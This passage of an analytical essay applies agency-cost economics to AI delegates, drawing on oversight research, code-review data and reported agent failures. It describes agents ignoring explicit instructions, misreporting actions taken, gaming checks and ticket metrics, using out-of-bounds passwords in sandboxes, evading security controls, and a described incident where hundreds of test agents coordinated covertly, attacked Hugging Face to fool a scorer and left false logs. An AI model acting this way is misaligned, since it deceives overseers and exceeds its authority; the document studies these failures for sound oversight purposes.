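On the manufacturer's ordinary orders, a check costs $30, a fault costs $200 and the manager catches every fault in the orders she checks, so the threshold is 15 per cent. The delegate gets 10 per cent of orders wrong, so the manager's 100 monthly checks cost $3,000 and save only $2,000. They may still be worth making if they help her notice when the fault rate passes 15 per cent, or stop a mistake from spreading to other orders. But if the rate rose from 10 to 14 per cent, the firm would lose another $7,200 a month on the 900 orders she doesn't check, and checking them would still cost more than it saved.

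A reviewer can catch more faults by rejecting more work, but she will also reject more good work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which measures how different good and bad work look to a reviewer. In its illustration, a reviewer scores 1.645 alone and 2.993 with an automated checker. If she wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good work either way, she catches 50 per cent of faults alone and 91 per cent with the checker. Alone, she could catch 79 per cent by rejecting 20 per cent of good work. The benefit of the checker depends on it making different mistakes from hers, so it shrinks if both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

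### Police patrols and fire alarms

So far the manager has chosen orders to check without knowing which are suspicious. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called this kind of search a "police patrol" and compared it with "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With fire alarms, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators usually prefer fire alarms, because other people do much of the work and legislators can spend their time on violations that somebody minds about. Apparent neglect of oversight could therefore be a preference for fire alarms.

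Suppose 50 of 1,000 tool orders are faulty and the manager catches half of the faulty orders she checks. Checking every order costs $3,000 and saves 25 × $50 = $1,250. Now suppose workers complain about 30 of the faulty orders and 19 of the good ones. Checking only those 49 costs $147 and saves 15 × $50 = $750. Now 61 per cent of the orders she checks are faulty, instead of 5 per cent, though she is no better at judging them. But she never checks the other 20 faulty orders.

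An alarm works only if somebody notices the fault. Workers notice a broken drill, but nobody outside the firm would notice that the delegate collected one quote instead of five for order 212. The suppliers it never asked don't know they missed a sale. The firm could tell them by publishing what it bought and at what price. Outsiders also need to know that an AI agent made the decision. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes identifiers that a deployer could attach to its agent to tell other parties what they are dealing with.

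The manager must also be able to learn something from the complaint. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, pointed out that scholars who equate delegation with abdication assume officials will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators. Other scholars assume oversight is enough to prevent this. Neither assumption is safe, as Order 645 for the expensive hydraulic seals shows. The cheaper supplier would complain about losing the sale whether or not its deliveries were reliable, so the manager would need the delegate's delivery records to judge the complaint.

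Somebody then has to act on the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that procedures for controlling agencies sometimes work only if individual legislators intervene afterwards. Legislators have a motive to intervene, because committees can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents (MacDonald and McGrath 2016). But a manager who chose the AI agent herself may prefer not to hear complaints about it. Passi and Singh recommend that firms using AI agents require access to records of incidents and an independent review, which would help when the person receiving the complaint has a stake in the answer.

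Patrols don't depend on anyone complaining, and the prospect of one may discourage misconduct. However, Gans and Holden (2026) find in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that random audits reliably deter AI agents only if evidence of misconduct survives.

### When doing gets cheap faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model of an economy in which AI makes work cheaper to do but not cheaper to check. In its simplest form,

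*cost of doing = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power*

*cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience*

A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good investment. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because somebody is responsible for the outcome in the meantime. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out.

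Firms automate a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage. They can afford to check it when checking costs less than the budget for that task. This gives four kinds of work:

| | **Affordable to check** | **Too expensive to check** |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Suppose we rank all tasks from easiest to hardest, and the results of harder tasks take longer to appear. AI can do the easiest 40 per cent more cheaply than people, and firms can afford to check the easiest 50 per cent, so they can check everything AI does. If computing power doubles, AI can do 80 per cent of tasks more cheaply than people, but firms can afford to check only 50 per cent, which leaves 30 per cent in the Runaway Risk Zone. If experts then lose a fifth of their experience, the share firms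 can afford to check falls to 40 per cent and the zone grows to 40 per cent.

Catalini and colleagues expect people to become less experienced because they gain much of their experience through routine work, which AI takes over first. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the related "codifier's curse", experts who correct an AI produce records that developers can use to train its successor. Experts may also become so scarce that their wages rise faster than their speed, so that hiring a better reviewer makes each check more expensive.

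Skipping a check can make financial sense for the firm and still be bad for everyone else, because *L* in the tolerated-slack formula covers only the firm's own losses. Suppose each faulty tool order costs the firm $50 and outsiders another $50. A manager who catches half the faults tolerates a fault rate of 12 per cent if the firm ignores the outsiders' losses, but only 6 per cent if it has to compensate them. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason. Firms may also skip checks that would be worth making. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight a firm achieves, which can be lower because of negligence as well as cost.

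The model's main prediction depends heavily on the assumption that computing power lowers the cost of doing work but not the cost of checking it. According to the summary in MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), the reasoning is that biology fixes how long checking takes. That is plausible if a person has to do all the checking unaided. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could help people check more, but warn that using one AI to verify another can create false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. How much AI can help a weaker overseer is partly an experimental question.

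### Weaker judges of stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models of different abilities oversee one another in four games. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden fault in a program. In Debate, it reads an argument between two models defending opposite answers, then picks an answer. In Mafia, five players try to identify a sixth who is secretly working against them. In Wargames, the overseer tries to contain an AI system in a simulated company.

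Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability by ratings based on which models' answers people prefer. A gap of 400 points means people would choose the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The researchers then fitted trends to their results and estimated how often oversight would succeed across that gap. Their estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one and every check has to succeed.

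| **Game** | **Estimated success at a 400-point gap** |
|---|---|
| **Debate** | 51.7% |
| **Mafia** | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor Code** | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | 9.4% |

Success generally fell as the gap widened. The 51.7 per cent success rate in Debate is almost no better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The rates in the other games were far lower, but an overseer acting at random would almost never win those. In Debate, greater capability helped judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped the model that planted the fault more than the one looking for it. These are simplified games and the models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. The variation between tasks is probably more informative, because it suggests that no single capability gap marks the point where oversight fails.

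Debate has worked better with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. When a single copy of the model argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

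The improvement is encouraging, but a judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time is still a weak check. If her mistakes fell evenly on true and false statements, she would catch 58 per cent of the false ones and reject 42 per cent of the true ones. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Individual confidence was also informative. Among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate, 75 per cent were right, but only 28 per cent of judges were that confident.

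AI judges benefited less consistently. Without any planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A firm that replaced its human judges with a small, cheap model could therefore lose accuracy by adding a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) helps explain when an opposing argument is useful. A strong model answered programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, compared with hearing only the answering model's defence, and made no difference in the other two. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. The critic helped when it was better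 than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested its claims instead of summarising them. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only five pairings.

Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 per cent worse. These results came from one pair of advisers. With a second pair, the judge's ability had no clear effect.

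A checker doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a substantially stronger one. On open-ended trivia questions, stronger checkers did better, presumably because they had learned more facts.

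### When assistance makes people worse at catching errors

If people and AI make different mistakes, combining them should work better than using either alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 people and 3,957 questions, on tasks that included spotting deception, judging whether an agent's plan was safe and checking facts. The most common answer among three people working without help was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so somebody who always knew which to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

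Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly moved, at 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's. But people's accuracy changed a good deal once Shi and colleagues separated the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly:

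| **Assistance** | **Accuracy where the model was wrong** | **Change where the model was right** |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet's suggestions** | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| **Gemini's subtasks** | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

An overseer is most useful when the model is wrong, and in those cases the assisted people did much worse. If those accuracies are used as *d* in the hand-tool example, Sonnet's suggestions would raise the tolerated fault rate from 16 to 29 per cent. The assistance would have to cut the cost of a check by 44 per cent to bring the rate back to 16 per cent.

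The study compared conditions but did not establish that the assistance caused the difference. The design of the assistance may also matter. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of supplying what it lacked. Automatic rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer did little better. The best rule in each of 260 set-ups was, on average, 0.3 points worse than relying on whichever source was more accurate. There is room to improve accuracy by combining human and AI answers, but no method in this study did so dependably.

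### A proof that a computer can check

Some work is easy to check however hard it was to do. 3-SAT is a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, and many proofs that other problems are hard assumed this. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the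 core algorithm with no human input.

Human researchers had failed to find this result, but they could check it without matching the AI's ability. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, so *d* is close to 1 and *c* is little more than the cost of running a program. The tolerated fault rate is then close to zero. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean means what they think it means, which takes expertise but usually far less work than following the whole proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Fortnow, so people could soon study the argument as well as rely on it.

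The case suggests an exception to the assumption in Catalini and colleagues' model. Writing a proof in enough detail for a computer to check has usually been slow and expensive for people. If AI lowers that cost, more computing power makes such results cheaper to check as well as to find. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the formal proof is a kind of bonding that reduces the principal's spending on monitoring.

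### Code that people have to review

Most work doesn't come with a proof. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes.

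The company's total number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. For every 100 changes at the start, these figures imply roughly the following:

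| | **Before** | **April 2026** |
|---|---|---|
| **All changes** | 100 | 310 |
| **Reviewed by a person** | 89 | 211 |
| **Reviewed with a written comment** | 39 | 65 |
| **Not reviewed by any person** | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers examined about 84 per cent of changes, up from about 19 per cent. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

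This needn't mean that reviewers stopped caring. A busy reviewer has to give up other work to make another check, so *c* rises with her workload. If *c* doubles, so does the fault rate she can sensibly tolerate.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to precede a bug fix than a new feature. The AI may have written sound code, the AI reviewers may have caught the faults, or the human reviews may never have caught many. Some faults may also not have been found yet, since these measures miss security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company had chosen to spend freely on AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

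Public code shows a similar pattern, though its cause is less clear. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes in their sample from GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that did occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for changes with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes. Among "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent before coding agents, so the people themselves account for part of the difference.

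A purchasing department could make some of its work easier to check, like the proof. If the delegate had to attach five signed quotes to every order, a simple program could count the quotes and verify the signatures, and it would reject order 212. It could also confirm that order 645 came with five quotes and that the delegate didn't choose the cheapest. It couldn't confirm that avoiding a late delivery was worth the extra $300, because nobody can write that as a rule a computer could check.

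## How much slack better-informed agents take

Nobody at the manufacturer can say for certain whether order 645, for the expensive hydraulic seals, was a mistake, so nobody can measure the delegate's slack by counting its bad orders. Economists who study human experts have the same problem, because they usually know less than the experts do. They get round it by comparing clients. If an expert does one thing for clients who know little and another for himself, or for clients who know as much as he does, the difference is an estimate of what the uninformed clients lose:

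*slack ≈ average result for informed clients − average result for uninformed clients*

The researcher doesn't need to know the right choice in any single case. Honest errors should largely cancel out, because an expert who misjudges the market for a client will also misjudge it when acting for himself. But the two groups being compared have to be alike in other ways. An informed client may also be better at explaining what she wants, and the researcher would then mistake the effects of unclear instructions for slack.

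### Estate agents selling their own houses

An estate agent who works on commission has little reason to wait for a better offer. Suppose he personally keeps 1.5 per cent of the price of a $300,000 house, and waiting would raise that price by 3.7 per cent, or $11,100. He would keep the whole increase if the house were his own, but when he sells it for a client, he gains about $167 and the client gets most of the rest. He can do better for himself by persuading the client to accept the first reasonable offer and moving on to the next house.

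Levitt and Syverson (2008) found in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* that agents' own houses sold for 3.7 per cent more than other houses with similar recorded features and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. A gap of 3.7 per cent on the $2 million that the manufacturer's delegate spends each month would come to $74,000.

The comparison fails if agents own better houses. In *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) found a similar premium of 3 to 4 per cent in Phoenix and Atlanta, but it disappeared once they accounted for the text describing each house. That text can mention features missing from the standard records, such as a new kitchen. In the version published in 2020, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and colleagues again concluded that earlier researchers had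 mistaken differences between houses for the effect of agents' superior knowledge.

This seriously challenges the best-known measurement of slack, though it may go too far. Agents usually write the descriptions, so if they take more trouble over their own houses, adjusting for the text also removes a real difference in effort. The 3.7 per cent is probably closer to an upper limit on the slack in these sales than to an average.

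### Doctors treating doctors

A better test varies the expert's incentives as well as the client's knowledge. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) studied caesarean sections in California between 1996 and 2005, comparing 3,286 first-time mothers who were physicians with more than half a million other first-time mothers from families with at least one college degree. In most hospitals, an obstetrician earned a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery. But about 15 per cent of births took place in hospitals owned by a health insurer, which paid most of its doctors a salary and saved money when they operated less.

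The percentages of mothers who had caesareans, before any adjustment, were:

| | Physicians | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| **Most hospitals** | 27.4 | 29.1 |
| **Insurer-owned hospitals** | 31.0 | 26.1 |

Mothers who were physicians had caesareans less often than other mothers where the operation paid more, and more often in the insurer's hospitals, where it cost the hospital money. After Johnson and Rehavi adjusted for the mothers' health and background, physicians had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital. The rate for other mothers, who were less informed, changed with the financial incentive and was almost 5 percentage points lower in the insurer's hospitals.

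That pattern is hard to explain as error, since an honest mistake about when to operate shouldn't change direction when the payment does. It also doesn't seem to come from a failure to make wishes clear, because the gap in the ordinary hospitals came entirely from unscheduled operations on women who had already gone into labour hoping to avoid one.

Physicians might differ from other mothers in ways unrelated to information, and Johnson and Rehavi checked some of these. In Texas, physicians whose specialties were relevant to childbirth or surgery had caesarean rates about 4 points below those of non-physicians, while other physicians' rates were only about 1 point below. Physicians were also less likely to have a caesarean than other patients of the same obstetrician. Those in the ordinary hospitals had fewer infections and serious tears, so they don't seem to have avoided surgery by taking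 more risks. Johnson and Rehavi couldn't rule out that obstetricians gave colleagues more attention. Only 520 physicians gave birth in the insurer's hospitals, so the second row of the table is less certain than the first.

Overall, physicians were 7 to 9 per cent less likely to have a caesarean in the ordinary hospitals. Johnson and Rehavi estimated that obstetricians across the United States earned about $30 million from the extra operations, whereas treating every patient as they treated physicians would have cut hospital and doctors' charges by nearly $2 billion. Insurers pay less than the listed charges, so the true saving would be smaller. Even so, the obstetricians' gain, or agency rent, was a tiny part of what the slack cost, and judging patients' losses by that gain would have badly underestimated them.

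### When more authority lowers prices

A principal who discovers slack may get lower prices by checking fewer purchases in advance, rather than more. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports an experiment with government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who needed auditors' approval for purchases. The experiment gave some officers more authority to buy without it. The prices they paid fell by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. The benefit was larger where the auditors had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year.

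The auditors were agents too, and their delays cost the government money. Bandiera and colleagues argue in *Autonomy*, a VoxDev summary of the research, that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. They recommend giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards.

The experiment measured the combined effect of the officers' and auditors' conduct, so it doesn't show how much slack the officers took. Some may have used their new freedom to favour friends while others found better prices. The experiment does show that an agent with more autonomy can produce better results for the principal. The manufacturer might gain in the same way if its manager took days to approve orders and suppliers charged more for the wait. But if officers in Punjab worked harder because they had more say, that part of the gain may not carry over to an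 AI delegate.

### International organisations

The World Health Organization has the same governments as its principals throughout, so nobody can compare how it treats informed and uninformed ones. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, therefore took four reactions by member states as signs of slack: hiring another agent to evaluate the organisation, setting up a committee to monitor it, cutting its budget and reducing its staff. They generally counted an organisation as a case of slack if it met with at least two of these.

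They examined 16 United Nations institutions, one of them at two different times, and found slack in 11 of the 17 cases. Two combinations of features accounted for nine of the 11. In both, the staffing rules favoured the organisation over its member states, for instance by letting it hire and promote its own professionals instead of borrowing officials from governments. In the first combination, outside groups also had wide access to the organisation. In the second, its leaders also passed much of their authority down to its departments, and its mandate was vague.

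These features don't always produce slack. The Food and Agriculture Organization had strong control over its own staff but showed little sign of slack. Heldt and colleagues attributed this partly to its narrow mandate and partly to its growing use of short contracts, which gave employees less time to establish themselves.

The figure of 11 cases in 17 does not measure how often UN bodies disobey. Heldt and colleagues included only institutions on which the UN's inspectors had published standardised reports. They also acknowledged that governments cut budgets for reasons other than slack, and that some slack goes unpunished. The measure can also count obedience as slack if the principals change their minds and punish an organisation for following its old instructions.

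Disagreement among the principals causes a similar problem. In 2011, UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, admitted Palestine as a member with support from Russia and from African and Arab states. The United States regarded this as slippage and withheld its contributions, but the states that supported admission presumably did not see it as slippage. A vague mandate makes such cases harder to judge, because it gives an organisation more room for slack and makes it less clear when the organisation has gone too far.

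### What users of AI agents report

An AI delegate leaves records that a doctor or an official does not, and these can help separate slack from error. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, grades incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and how much it did to hide this. An agent that misreads a request scores low on both, even if it does a lot of damage.

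Most users can't judge either of these. They can only say that the agent did something they didn't want. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected such complaints from 163,487 posts in eight communities on the website Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They left out cases where the agent simply lacked the ability to do the job, such as failing to solve a coding problem. That left 6,623 reports of failures in how an agent carried out its work, which they sorted into 23 kinds. The following eight made up almost three-quarters of the total:

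| What the agent did | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| **Kept running without making progress** | 15.4% |
| **Ignored an explicit instruction** | 13.0% |
| **Departed from the expected or agreed course** | 11.5% |
| **Reported actions it had not taken** | 10.3% |
| **Used far more resources than the task needed** | 9.1% |
| **Did work outside the task** | 7.5% |
| **Took a serious step without asking** | 4.2% |
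| **Passed a check but missed the point of the task** | 1.9% |

Only some of these behaviors are clearly slack. Unclear instructions can't explain why an agent ignored an explicit one, although the agent may have lost track of it in a long task. They could easily explain work outside the task, because people often ask for something to be fixed without saying where to stop. An agent that runs for hours without progress seems more likely to be malfunctioning than shirking, since shirking would save effort.

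The last row describes the case closest to slippage. In one report, a company measured an agent by how quickly it resolved support requests, and the agent began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Even then, the agent may not have had aims of its own, since it was improving its score on the measure the company had chosen.

The table doesn't show how often agents fail. About 2.7 per cent of the posts described a failure, but people post about all sorts of things, and nobody knows how many tasks they had delegated. Users are also more likely to write about dramatic failures. The changes over time don't show how often agents fail either. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of reports over the 18 months, while endless running and wasted resources took a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models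 got better at following instructions and that users then gave them bigger jobs.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people, mostly software engineers or researchers, who regularly delegated work to AI agents. Each read about five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. They had experienced the failure in 187 of the 365 cases (51 per cent). Of the 17 people asked about agents running endlessly, 11 had seen it. Four of another 17 had seen an agent pass a check without achieving its purpose, and 5 of 17 had seen one get around a security control.

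These figures are about people, and they say surprisingly little about tasks. If a failure happens in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that a user meets it at least once in *n* tasks is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a failure affected one task in 500, 86 per cent of users who had each delegated 1,000 tasks would experience it at least once. So a kind of failure that most users have experienced may still be rare, and heavy users will have experienced more kinds than light users.

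Users also overlook failures. At the start of the survey, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure of this kind from memory. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Users generally expected the kinds of failure they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. The low figure for evaded security controls could therefore mean either that agents rarely evade them or that users often miss it when they do.

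Rewriting the instructions was the most common longer-term change users proposed, at 36 per cent, which suggests that they saw many failures as at least partly a matter of wording. They were more inclined to restrict an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and they planned to check the work themselves when the agent had misreported it. One user threw away an agent's changes and redid the job by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious. Ratings like this leave out much of what Jensen and Meckling would count as agency cost.

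### Reports and rules in research projects

Researchers can see more when they set the task themselves. For example, they might ask an agent to find a better way of training AI, and it might run many experiments, find very little and write up the project as a success.

The poor results would show a lack of ability, not slack. The overstatement is a separate fault, because even an agent that fails can report its failure accurately. A manager who read only the write-up might pay for more of the same work. It would be harder to say whether the overstatement was slack or another error. If the agent's own results plainly contradicted its claims, it had the information it needed to report them correctly. If the results were ambiguous, it may have misjudged them, as human researchers often do.

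Broken rules are easier to classify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, adds that the agents ignored explicit rules on how long to spend exploring, how often to have an AI tool review their work, and how long the paper could be.

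The page limit was clear, and an agent that can run a week of experiments can presumably count pages, so it may have set the limit aside in favour of something else. It may also have gradually lost track of the limit over six days, since the study lists "instruction drift" among the agents' recurring failures. The principal gets a paper of the wrong length in either case, but a reminder halfway through would help with forgetfulness and might do nothing about a settled tendency to disregard limits. The study covers only two projects, both unusually long and open-ended, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents break rules in a typical hour of work.

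### Rates in a test environment

Companies that train AI models can count how often a model oversteps when it has the chance. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, with gaps deliberately left in the sandbox. The older version uses passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 30 of 100 test scenarios, and the newer version does so in 3.

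These would be true rates, since the company knows how many scenarios it ran. But each scenario gives the model an opportunity that most ordinary tasks do not, so

*rate in ordinary use = share of tasks with an opportunity × share of opportunities taken*

If one task in 100 offered such an opportunity, and both versions behaved as they did in the tests, the older version would overstep in 30 of every 10,000 tasks and the newer one in 3. The share of tasks with an opportunity will vary widely between firms. A company that leaves passwords in shared folders offers many more opportunities than one that doesn't.

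The share of opportunities taken may also differ outside the tests, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The counts wouldn't show how many of these acts the model knew were out of bounds, either. An agent that finds a password and uses it to finish a job may know it is overstepping, or may think the password was provided for its use.

A tenfold difference between versions would still matter, because a customer that had measured the older version's slack would know little about the newer version's.

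### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. It had delegated the narrow job of solving the problems, with each agent working alone in its own sandbox. OpenAI was the vendor, deployer and user, so it was better placed to understand these agents than any customer would be.

Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging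 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get the scoring program to accept false solutions. If they are right, protecting the answers better would not remove the main motive for another break-in.

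On either account this was slack. OpenAI wanted to learn what its agents could do, and it could not have learned that from a high score earned with a false solution. Error is a poor explanation for several days of organised work by hundreds of agents. Unclear instructions are not a much better explanation, because at least one agent understood the situation well enough to refuse. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes that agent calling another agent's actions "malicious".

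The agents were reading one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent, and the share that joined the attack (700 out of 1,200, or 58 per cent) is a poor guide to how often agents will join one when they get the chance. If a few early messages persuaded most of the others, the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Different early messages might have produced no attack, or one that nearly every agent joined. The agents were also working on hacking problems, which few purchasing delegates do.

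The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and a reader of the report criticised the company for its restrictive terms of access. Some of the agents' records were false, so the investigators could not trust every log. The case shows that large-scale slack can happen inside a leading AI company without anyone having asked for it. It can't show how often this happens, since investigators study incidents in which something has already gone wrong.

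### Testing a delegate with informed and uninformed users

None of these studies of AI agents compares informed clients with uninformed ones, as the studies of houses and births did. That method is better suited to AI agents than to obstetricians, because a firm can give an AI agent the same job twice, once as an informed client and once as an uninformed one.

The manufacturer's manager could run each of 200 past requests twice in a simulated market, once as written and once with a note saying that she had already collected quotes for the item and would compare them with the delegate's choice. She would have to leave out the quotes themselves, because they would help the delegate buy better even if it had not been taking any slack. If the delegate paid an average of $2,000 without the note and $1,960 with it, the $40 difference would come to $40,000 a month over 1,000 orders.

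The delegate's misjudgments of the market, and any vagueness in her request, would be the same in both versions and should mostly cancel out. But any slack that the delegate takes regardless of what she knows would cancel out too. If it always favours one supplier, for instance, the prices will match and she won't detect the favouritism. The note might also make the delegate search for longer than the saving is worth, so she would need to count the extra time and computing.

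A delegate that recognised the simulation might behave well in both versions. To avoid this, she could add the note to a random half of her real orders. She would have to collect quotes for those orders to keep the note true, and at $30 a check the quotes would cost $15,000 a month, reducing whatever she saved.

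## Who holds the residual rights over an AI delegate

A user can lack power over an AI delegate without the delegate having gained that power. Suppose the manager notices that her delegate keeps favouring large suppliers, although she never told it to. The vendor's training may have produced the habit, a colleague may have written it into the delegate's standing instructions, or the online marketplace where it shops may list large suppliers first.

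At least five parties share the residual right to decide what an AI delegate's instructions leave open:

| Party | Means of deciding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor** | Training and updates | An update makes the delegate warier of new suppliers |
| **Deployer** | Configuration | The manufacturer bars contracts longer than a year |
| **User** | Prompts | The manager asks for local firms this month |
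| **Platform** | Access to accounts | A marketplace blocks automated buyers |
| **State** | Laws and orders | A government makes the vendor withdraw the model |

The manager can reword a prompt in a minute, but the prompt works only within the limits that the vendor and the organisation set. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes vendor, organisation and user as three levels of control. Organisations and users can configure and instruct a commercial model, but they can't undo its training.

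### How far a customer's reasons can move a model

Park tested how much room that training leaves, using 20 business dilemmas. Each had two defensible options, one that served profit or convenience and one that was more cautious and closer to the principles AI vendors publish. In one dilemma, an audit finds that a supplier's working conditions meet the law but fall short of the company's own standards, and switching suppliers would cost more.

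Each model answered every question 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding immediate savings, a company close to bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen the profitable option. That made 4,000 one-letter answers per model. Park counted a reversal when a model chose the cautious option at least half the time without pressure but less than half the time under pressure.

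Park compared OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after. In alignment training, a vendor adapts a raw model to follow instructions and respect values such as safety and honesty.

| | Dilemmas where it favoured caution | Average share of cautious answers in those dilemmas | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
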